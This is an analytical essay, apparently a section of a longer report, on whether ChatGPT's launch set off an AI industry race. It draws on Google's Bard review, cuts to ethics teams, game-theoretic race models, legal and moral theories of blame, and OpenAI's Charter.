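Google asked employees to test Bard before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar", according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Another wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the post.

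In Google's formal review in March, two members of its Responsible Innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles, also recommended blocking Bard's release. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. Gennai disputes this, saying that advising for or against an experiment was not the reviewers' job, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders then made the decision. In both accounts, the reviewers thought Bard was not ready and more senior people released it.

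Gennai had prepared her group for compromises in December. Google scored its products for readiness, and they still needed 100% on child safety. But she suggested that 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. According to slides from that winter, Google prioritized accuracy and safety in its chatbot search engine, but for some other products it planned to curb hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent it.

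These records show unusually directly that a company relaxed its standards within weeks of a rival's success, but they don't show that the standards had been strict before. Most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary, and the company had pushed out Gebru in 2020 and her co-leader Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Some employees also thought the checks on Bard were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

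Microsoft employees warned about chatbot technology, and the company reorganized its Ethics and Society team, before ChatGPT launched, so the launch cannot explain either event. Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, responded that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that Microsoft had linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate.

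ChatGPT's success may explain the urgency that followed at other technology companies. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, told colleagues in an email that worrying now about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. Executives at Meta seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that its BlenderBot had been boring because Meta had made it safe, and Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals.

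Cuts to safety staff are harder to attribute to the race. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their responsible-AI teams by late March 2023. But technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year, so these cuts may have been part of the wider layoffs. They do suggest that the four companies did not think the race required more safety work.

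### Plans older than ChatGPT

Microsoft would have released an AI-powered Bing even if ChatGPT had never launched. In the summer of 2022, Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English letters. He decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft's weekly releases in early 2023 came from plans made that summer, though ChatGPT's popularity gave the company a reason to take more risks with them.

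OpenAI had also been preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. So even without ChatGPT, Google would have faced a chatbot in Bing and a much stronger OpenAI model by about that spring. Those products might have alarmed Google just as much. If so, the launch brought Google's code red forward by a few months. But nobody knows whether they would have attracted as large an audience as ChatGPT did, and the size of that audience was a large part of what alarmed Google.

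Several of the new entrants also existed before the launch. Researchers had left Google to found Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and other companies that build or use large language models, and You.com and Perplexity already offered search through a chatbot by January 2023. The large companies had been competing for AI researchers for about a decade, according to Observatory's *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, another reprint from The New York Times, describes a "ferocious competition" for control of the technology years before OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023.

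The launch therefore changed a competition in AI that already existed. The large companies had been competing mainly for researchers and results, and had released little of their best work to the public. After the launch, they competed to get products to as many people as possible.

### Three years of acceleration

The longer after November 2022 an event happened, the more causes it had besides the launch. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. The timing suggests a response to ChatGPT. The merger was also a reversal for Hassabis, who had once tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that he and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to the effort, and that their lawyers and bankers spent three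 years on it.

The launch led to some of the later investment, but not all of it. Microsoft invested $10 billion soon after the launch, but OpenAI had already been raising money by then. By March 2023, Elon Musk was recruiting people to build a competitor in direct response to ChatGPT's success. The far larger sums of later years depended on many other things, including how fast the models improved and how much customers would pay for them. By 2026, OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year and testing advertisements, while Google could pay for much of its AI from its other profits.

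The race eventually put pressure on OpenAI too. In 2024 nine current and former employees warned that the company was putting profits and growth first in what they called a "reckless" race, as beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* summarizes. Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, told Axios that Google's Gemini models had forced OpenAI into its own code red at the end of 2025, three years after Google's. That code red can be traced back through Gemini and Google's code red to the launch of ChatGPT, but many companies made thousands of decisions in between, and the launch explains much less about December 2025 than about December 2022.

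### From research field to market

Hassabis said in a talk at Stanford, published as a transcript by McDowell (2026), that he had worried for more than a decade that companies would race once they understood how important AI was. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, with the best researchers criticizing each other's ideas and testing each step. He thinks AGI might have arrived ten years later that way. In the meantime, researchers would have used parts of the technology for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, so the public would have had some of the benefits before then.

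"But then chatbots changed that", Hassabis said. He was surprised by how well transformers could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. That turned AI into a commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money, and produced perhaps the most ferocious competition there has ever been. He described it as a prisoners' dilemma, the harsher of the two games in the first section. The United States and China are now rivals in this race, as well as the companies. Hassabis had told Axios in 2025 (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

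Hassabis blames the discovery that language models were so useful more than he blames any one company. In his account, someone was likely to sell models this useful, and the launch mattered because it showed everybody how useful they were. He has a stake in this account, since he runs one of the main competitors, and Mallaby reports a common criticism that he is consumed with winning. The CERN-style project he describes would also have suited DeepMind, which led the field at the time, and OpenAI's founders had feared that lead. But his account fits the evidence from Google well, and he has little to gain by admitting that his own company is caught in a race to the bottom.

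### Safety work under pressure

Two studies from 2026 examine the effects of such a race more systematically. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through their policies, public statements and press coverage. All four kept their ethics principles and review teams, but those teams often had little influence on decisions when the company was in a hurry. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image. Reviewers may have only an advisory role, too little time, or no clear way to escalate an objection. Bard's reviewers, for example, could write an assessment but could not stop the release.

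The study cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that already had public disputes over ethics and included no comparable company under less pressure. One person coded all the documents, and the study included no interviews. Public documents can also miss conflict inside a company. Frimpong found conflict at Microsoft less visible than at Google or OpenAI, although The New York Times had interviewed Microsoft employees who described warnings and a dismantled ethics team.

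In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as they were.

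A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The figure is an average of expert opinions, and it covers rivalry between states as well as companies. When they assumed that people would take practical precautions, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not one of them.

### Was the race harmful?

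In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter that described "an out-of-control race" and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Struckman and Kupiec, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of them. Hardly any had expected a pause, and most did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and power in the hands of a few companies. All of them thought that AI was moving too fast. Because they had signed a letter that said so, their agreement doesn't show what experts in general believed, but their answers do show that people could object to the pace without expecting human extinction.

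One signatory, the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, explained why speed might be worse in AI than in other software. Programmers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but Rosman thinks some AI failures might leave no second chance. Fordyce and Murray (2023) report in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* that even Pichai, a month after opening Bard, acknowledged a mismatch between the pace of the technology and the pace at which society adapts. He was still optimistic because so many people had started worrying early.

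One argument for the race is that it gave more people access to capable AI. Before it, a handful of firms decided what the rest of the world could try. Google's best models were hard even for its own engineers to use, according to a former employee, and some engineers tried other companies' models instead. Competition then gave the public several capable chatbots, with free versions, within months. Hassabis says that everyone can now use roughly what the leading laboratories have only a few months later, and that young people in India welcome AI because they no longer have to go to Silicon Valley for such tools. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google manager who had worked on its chatbots, also saw good changes come out of the code red. Some defenders would add that the public and legislators began to take AI seriously.

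Giving the public access did not require this much haste, though. Google could have spent another three months on Bard and still released it in 2023. Hurrying gave people three extra months of use, when they could already talk to ChatGPT, but it meant releasing a product that Google's own reviewers thought unready. That looks like a poor tradeoff, but not a disastrous one, since neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times described anyone hurt by following Bard's advice.

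The larger question is whether the race left too little time to prepare for far more powerful systems. Suppose the race brings the benefits of advanced AI forward by *T* years, each year of those benefits is worth *b*, and the hurry adds *d* to the probability of a catastrophe that does harm *C*. The race is harmful on balance if *dC* is greater than *Tb*. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 200 years of benefits, and the race brings the benefits forward by the ten years in Hassabis's estimate, it is harmful on balance if it adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk. If it brings them forward by only one year, the threshold is half a percentage point.

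The 16.6% from Saeri and colleagues is the experts' estimate of the danger from all such competition, most of which has causes besides the launch, so it cannot simply be used as *d*. Nobody has a good estimate of *d*. But *d* need not be large for the risk to outweigh the benefits of the race, since most people would have got those benefits anyway, only later, and a catastrophe might be permanent. The chatbots rushed out in 2023 probably did more good than harm, but the race they were part of is much harder to defend unless the companies use some of the time they have gained to make the next systems safe.

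## Could OpenAI have foreseen the race?

OpenAI's leaders say that ChatGPT's success surprised them, and there is little reason to doubt it. But people can badly underestimate the size of an effect and still have good reason to expect it. OpenAI is to blame for the race only if its leaders expected rivals to hurry, or should have expected it from what they knew by 30 November 2022.

### What the staff expected

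The launch was a minor event inside the company. Many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not notice it, according to the Atlantic report that Willison (2023) quotes. Staff joked about the phrase "low-key research preview" and put it on laptop stickers. The highest bet in the office pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and ChatGPT reached about ten times that in five days. Altman seems to have had similar expectations. He told investors in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", as Kahn reported.

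OpenAI had good reasons to expect little reaction to ChatGPT. Developers could already pay to use models from the GPT-3.5 series, and no rival had panicked. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, described ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. Outsiders also underestimated how soon AI would improve. Machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected that AI would need years to write an essay for a high-school history class.

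According to Willison, Agarwal later said that the staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising other people might find them. Outside testers could have corrected for this, but the ones OpenAI used were lukewarm about the product.

However, the bets reveal little about what people thought possible, because people in a pool name the number they think most likely. Someone who bet on 50,000 users might still have thought there was a one-in-fifty chance of a million. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, had expected it to gain a following, though not a mainstream one. On launch day, Altman wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

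### What OpenAI knew about races

To predict a race, OpenAI's leaders also needed some idea of how competitors respond to one company's success. The company was unusually well informed on this subject because its own researchers had written about it.

In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues start by considering a company that is certain to be first. It invests in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make that worthwhile. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to measure the risks.

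Once the company has competitors, safety cuts at one firm lead to cuts at the others, as the first section described. The firms may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems, and they can keep cutting until winning is barely worth it. Close competition makes this worse, and so does distrust, because a company that visibly trusts a rival less gives that rival a reason to trust it less.

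Askell and colleagues did not predict the race, and they wrote more about developing AI than about launching products. To apply their analysis to ChatGPT, a reader in 2022 also had to infer that a popular chatbot would show competitors that they were behind and that first place was worth more than they had thought. People who run a technology company should not find that inference difficult.

Their paper builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team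 values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

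The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with *μ* = 1.5. The percentages are the chances of a disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually does too. When everyone's capability is public, for example, a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. ChatGPT gave competitors a clearer view of what OpenAI could do and drew in new companies. Judging by the model, the new companies were probably the bigger problem, since the last two columns differ little.

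The model assumes that a race for a single prize has already begun, so it could not have been used to predict that a free chatbot would start one. But people at OpenAI knew the model, since Askell and colleagues cited it in 2019, and it gave them a reason to ask whether a public release would attract more competitors.

Later research has refined these ideas. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a model in which the outcome depends on trust, and firms that trust each other too little race until disaster is certain. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another, in which extra resources can make firms safer when only a few firms are competing. Nobody at OpenAI could have read this research in 2022, but the 2019 analysis already covered trust, and the 2013 model covered the number of competitors.

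OpenAI also had practical experience of competition from its image generator, DALL-E 2. It had limited access for fear of misuse, then opened the tool to more people soon after Midjourney and Stability AI released rivals. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had put business concerns ahead of safety, while OpenAI says it widened access only after careful testing. Either way, its leaders had seen other companies release similar products within months, and if the employee is right, OpenAI had itself dropped a precaution in response.

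OpenAI's Charter had warned of a competitive race since 2018. The company had also rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumoured chatbot from Anthropic, so its leaders can hardly have been surprised that other companies would rush to respond to ChatGPT.

OpenAI studied the risk of a race for its next model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published in March 2023, uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing, publicity and pricing of GPT-4's release might affect this risk. It had been planning that release since early August 2022 and launched ChatGPT while the planning was under way. The system card does not date the forecasts, but they compare GPT-4's publicity with GPT-3's rather than ChatGPT's,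 which is a slight hint that the work began before ChatGPT came out.

A defender can reply that OpenAI studied GPT-4 because it was the powerful model, whereas ChatGPT used an older one. Focusing on the most powerful model was a sensible way to test for dangerous abilities, but a poor way to predict how competitors would react, because they respond to public attention as well as technical progress.

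### The kind of harm and its size

Courts have long had to decide how accurately a careless person must be able to foresee harm to be liable for it. In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water, so in 1961 the Privy Council in London held that they did not have to pay for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

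Courts are stricter about the size of the harm. Under the thin-skull rule, a careless person is liable for the whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In 1962, an English court applied the rule to an employer whose worker was burned on the lip by molten metal. The burn triggered a cancer that killed him, and the employer was liable for his death because it could have foreseen a burn.

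If blame follows the same pattern, expecting only 100,000 users does not excuse OpenAI, because its leaders could foresee that competitors would hurry. The AI industry was also fragile, in that one launch could easily start a race, since Google had unreleased chatbots and Microsoft was already preparing its own.

The answer depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Competitors respond to almost every successful product, and a company isn't usually blamed for that. The description has to include what makes the response harmful, which is that companies release AI with fewer checks than they would otherwise have made. Askell and colleagues had described exactly that. It is less clear whether anyone should have predicted that Google would do it, because Google had been so cautious.

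The thin-skull rule also applies only to someone who has already done wrong. If the employer had taken proper care, it would have owed nothing for the cancer. So the rule can increase OpenAI's blame only if releasing ChatGPT was careless.

In a second case about the same fire, brought by the owners of two damaged ships, the evidence was different. In 1966 the Privy Council held that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognized a slight risk of fire, and that a reasonable person does not ignore even a slight risk of serious harm when it is easy to avoid. Releasing a chatbot, unlike spilling oil, had benefits to weigh against the risk.

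### A 2% chance of mass uptake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's leaders should have seen a 2% chance that the public would take up ChatGPT on a huge scale and set off a race. Releasing it at once, instead of with GPT-4 in March, would bring 1 unit of benefit, mostly from earlier feedback. A race would do 200 units of harm, after subtracting the chatbot's benefits to millions of users. The expected harm would be 0.02 × 200, or 4 units, which is four times the benefit. Releasing at once would therefore be a bad bet, even with a 98% chance of turning out well.

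In general, releasing at once is worthwhile only if its benefit, *B*, is greater than *uH*, where *u* is the chance of mass uptake and *H* is the net harm that follows from it. The table gives the expected harm, *uH*, for a range of values, to compare with a benefit of 1.

| | 0.1% chance of mass uptake | 2% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm of 10** | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Harm of 200** | 0.2 | 4 | 20 |
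| **Harm of 5,000** | 5 | 100 | 500 |

The release at least breaks even at all three probabilities if the harm is 10, and is a mistake at all three if the harm is 5,000. The chance of mass uptake changes the result only in the middle row, where the release breaks even at 0.5%. The size of the harm is therefore usually more important than the chance of mass uptake, and it is also harder to estimate, so the executives' surprise at ChatGPT's popularity is a weaker defence than it first appears.

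A stronger defense is that the harm was small. If Bing and GPT-4 would have started much the same race in the spring, the launch only brought it forward by a few months, and the top row may be the right one. But Altman told the same audience in January that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us". Someone who believes that cannot easily choose the top row unless he also thinks that a race hardly changes the risk or would have come anyway.

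OpenAI could also have capped the number of users, as it had with DALL-E 2. Suppose a cap would have reduced the benefit by 0.3 units, to 0.7, and lowered the chance of mass uptake to 0.2%. The expected result is a gain of 0.3 units (0.7 − 0.4), compared with a loss of 3 for an open release and 0 for waiting until March. In practice, a cap might have worked less well, since much of the excitement spread through screenshots on Twitter, and a few thousand users could have posted plenty of those. It would still have been a precaution with little downside, and OpenAI could have lifted it at any time.

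### Whether ignorance excuses

No published account mentions anyone at OpenAI making even a rough comparison of this sort before the launch. If the executives did not think about a race, that excuses them only if they were not to blame for failing to do so.

The philosopher Holly Smith analyses culpable ignorance as two acts. Someone fails to learn something they should have learned, and later does harm as a result. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it, because he has not read the medical journal that would have warned him. OpenAI's leaders had less excuse than the doctor for missing the warning, since their own staff had written it. Askell had moved to Anthropic by 2022, but her co-author Miles Brundage still worked at OpenAI. ChatGPT launched on two weeks' notice, which gave people like him little time to raise the subject.

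Another philosopher, Gideon Rosen, thinks this kind of blame is rarer than most people suppose. In his view, people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, and that requires an earlier moment when they knowingly did wrong, perhaps by skipping a check they knew they should make. Nobody has shown there was such a moment at OpenAI.

William FitzPatrick replies that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from overconfidence or from a lack of interest in awkward questions, as long as it is reasonable to expect better of them. His standard seems the better one for a company, which can make sure that somebody always asks a particular question, whatever its executives are thinking about. OpenAI did ask whether GPT-4 could contribute to a race.

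### Hindsight and luck

An outcome looks more predictable once people know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people descriptions of little-known historical events. People who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than people who were not told. Outcome bias is a related mistake, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. The risk was the same in each version of the story, but people rated the decision more highly when the patient lived.

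Both biases count against OpenAI, so evidence from before the launch deserves more weight than later comments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in January 2025 that AI companies were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", in which some could cut corners to catch up and so push everyone to speed up, according to Fortune (2025). Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, has called the competition "a race to the bottom". Both describe much the same process as the 2019 paper, which is some evidence that the paper was right about the industry but cannot establish what Altman should have expected in 2022.

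Setting these biases aside still leaves the question of whether luck can affect how much blame someone deserves. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem of moral luck famous in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, people blame him for the death. If no child appears, they blame him only for neglecting the brakes, although he was just as careless. Nagel points out that this conflicts with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control.

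Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot, before ChatGPT came out. If it had been popular, it might have alarmed Google just as much, yet hardly anyone blames Meta for risking a race. Part of the reason may be that BlenderBot was too dull to have much chance of success, so Meta was taking a smaller risk. But much of the difference in blame seems to come from what happened after the launches. Anyone who thinks that luck in how things turn out should not affect blame has to blame Meta more than people usually do, or OpenAI less.

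Williams discusses a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice, so Gauguin cannot know when he makes it whether it is justified. OpenAI's leaders might hope for a similar justification if AI turns out well. But Williams accepts that even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he has wronged, and many more people have a stake in how AI turns out than had a stake in Gauguin's career.

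Williams also describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and people would think worse of him if he got over it too easily. So even if the launch was blameless, we could reasonably expect the people who decided on it to feel differently about the race from people who only watched it.

### After the first million users

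OpenAI could reasonably plead surprise for only a few days after the launch. By 5 December it knew that ChatGPT had more than a million users, and by 21 December the press had reported Google's code red. When its servers became overloaded, OpenAI could have closed sign-ups instead of adding computing power, though this would have had a limited effect because competitors had already seen the demand. Over the next three months OpenAI made four larger decisions, some easier to defend than others.

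OpenAI opened a waiting list for a paid ChatGPT subscription in January 2023 and began charging $20 a month in February, while keeping a free version. According to Kahn, it was projecting a loss of about $545 million for 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and Altman said the computing for each chat cost a few cents. The subscription helped pay for a service that OpenAI was already providing.

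The Microsoft investment, announced in January, also helped to cover OpenAI's costs, but its terms gave both companies a reason to sell products quickly. Once OpenAI's first investors had earned back their money, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI forecast that its revenue would pass $1 billion in 2024. By January it was also supplying the model for the new Bing, so its leaders knew that Microsoft was about to challenge Google directly.

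In March OpenAI let developers build the model behind ChatGPT into their own products, at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. This benefited small companies, which could now afford chatbots. It also put pressure on rivals to cut their prices and release something comparable, which OpenAI had good reason to expect after the events of December.

OpenAI's foresight is easiest to prove for its release of GPT-4 on 14 March. Its forecasters had predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3. The company's analysis found that the most likely international effect was more demand for competitors' products in other countries. OpenAI added that it had learned from "recent deployments", apparently referring to ChatGPT, that quiet publicity does not always help when a new ability is easy to use. It then released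 GPT-4 without the further delay, and Brockman demonstrated the model in a live video.

In OpenAI's favour, it spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and it gave the risk of acceleration as one reason for the wait. A company that did not care about a race would have released the model sooner. But competitors may have learned little from this restraint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that not all signals are intentional, and by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, rivals had been responding to ChatGPT for more than three months.

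Judged by what OpenAI's leaders could foresee, the case for blame is stronger for GPT-4 and the cheap developer access than for the ChatGPT launch. In November they should have recognized a risk, but by March they could see the race and had a forecast of how to slow it. The case is weaker on causation, because Google and Microsoft were already racing and a delay by OpenAI could no longer have prevented that. Waiting another six months might still have given Google less reason to hurry its next model. OpenAI did not publish how much its forecasters expected a delay to slow the race, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a slowdown it gave up by going ahead.

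## Did the launch go against OpenAI's Charter?

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), when it was a small nonprofit with nothing to sell. The Charter includes a pledge, unusual for a technology developer, to stop competing with a rival in some circumstances and help it instead. Critics of the launch can cite this pledge, though defenders can cite other parts of the document.

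### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI worries in the Charter's "Long-term safety" section that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race that leaves too little time for safety. In the stop-and-assist clause, it commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It leaves the details to later agreements but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

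OpenAI states in the Charter's "Technical leadership" section that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because arguing for good policy and safety would not be enough. It promises under "Cooperative orientation" to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". It also expects to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

The clause is the Charter's only firm commitment about rivals, and it is narrow. It applies only once AGI is close, and OpenAI's duty then depends on which project is ahead and how careful that project is.

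| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is closer to AGI** | OpenAI must stop competing and help | No duty to stop |
| **OpenAI is closer to AGI** | No duty to stop | No duty to stop |

The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether that clause applies. A company that believes it is ahead never has to stop. If two careful companies had both adopted the clause and each thought it was ahead, they would keep racing until one built AGI, and neither would have violated the clause.

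### The letter of the Charter

The launch did not break the clause. No project was close to AGI in November 2022, and hardly anyone then thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2024. The rumour that alarmed OpenAI's executives was about a chatbot. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published three months after the launch, describes the clause as a pledge not to race "in late-stage AGI development". By then OpenAI had an interest in reading the clause narrowly, but that reading fits the 2018 wording.

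A defender can even argue that the Charter called for something like the launch, since staying at the cutting edge is expensive and OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected to need substantial resources. But that passage is about what a company can build, and ChatGPT ran on an older model than the one OpenAI had nearly finished. OpenAI would have been just as advanced without releasing the chatbot. The launch did help it attract money and talent, but executives who expected a small audience can hardly have been counting on that.

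The promise to cooperate is harder to apply. OpenAI tried to release before Anthropic, and no published account mentions any attempt to talk to Anthropic first. But companies can compete over products while cooperating on safety research, so one hurried release does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise about its general conduct. The launch is harder to defend against the Charter's line about publishing less. OpenAI accepted in 2018 that it should sometimes hold back work because of what others might do with it, and competitors can learn from a popular product as well as from a paper.

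### A pledge that starts late

People were arguing about the clause three months before the launch. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), a forum post by an OpenAI employee, cited it as evidence against the idea that OpenAI was unaware of the risks of a race. One reader replied that they had never heard anyone make that claim, and that the usual complaint was that OpenAI knew about the danger and made it worse anyway.

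Another reader thought that stopping at the last minute was much better than nothing, but didn't understand why the same worry hadn't affected OpenAI's earlier decisions. This reader wanted 20 years rather than 10 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and thought OpenAI had used up some of that time by releasing GPT-3 in 2020, which showed everyone that large language models worked. The reader suggested applying the clause whenever OpenAI would otherwise decide to start racing.

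A calculation supports the reader's worry. Suppose that AGI is 12 years away at an unhurried pace, and that a race doubles the speed of progress. After four years of racing, the companies have done eight years' worth of work and would finish the rest in two more years, so the example trigger is met. If the clause works perfectly and everyone slows to the unhurried pace, the remaining work takes four years, and AGI arrives after eight years instead of 12. Safety researchers have lost four years even though OpenAI has kept its word.

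OpenAI's reaction to the rumour also fits poorly with the reasoning behind the clause. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Amodei had pressed for the clause while at OpenAI. Four years later, OpenAI hurried to get ahead of his new company, Anthropic. The clause would have required OpenAI to help Anthropic if Anthropic had been close to AGI. Anthropic had only a chatbot, so OpenAI had no such duty, but executives who took the clause's reasoning seriously might have hesitated to treat a careful rival's progress as an emergency.

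Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had also recently been reminded of how releases affect competitors when they reviewed a draft of Hilton's post. In the published version, Hilton wrote that GPT-3 and the service that sold access to it had created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around large language models. He thought OpenAI had not predicted this, and that doing so would have been hard but not impossible.

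Defenders also argue that the launch fit the Charter's purpose, not just its wording. A former employee said in the same discussion that many people at OpenAI thought very little useful safety work could be done so far ahead of AGI, so losing years early on mattered little. Some also worried about a "hardware overhang". If AI research goes slowly while chips keep improving, developers will one day have a lot of spare computing power, and progress could then be explosive. They thought moving quickly now would use up that spare power and slow down the last stage, which is the one OpenAI worried about in the Charter.

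The former employee thought the overhang was real and mattered more than the direct safety work lost by moving faster. But they thought other downsides, such as less time for the community of safety researchers to grow, were larger still, and concluded that OpenAI had not adequately considered the harm of speeding up. That conclusion seems right about the launch in particular. The overhang argument might justify steady early progress, but it doesn't justify releasing a chatbot in November instead of March, and nobody has reported that the executives had that argument in mind.

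OpenAI later took some credit for the competition. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, its December 2024 case for restructuring, attributes "vibrant competition" partly to the company's own progress, and gives commercial products similar to ChatGPT as an example. It also mentions others' work on safety, so OpenAI was not boasting of a race to cut corners. But a company that takes credit for inspiring its competitors cannot easily deny any part in their haste.

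### Is a charter a promise?

In 2018, Altman said of the Charter, "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that" (quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring by Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025).

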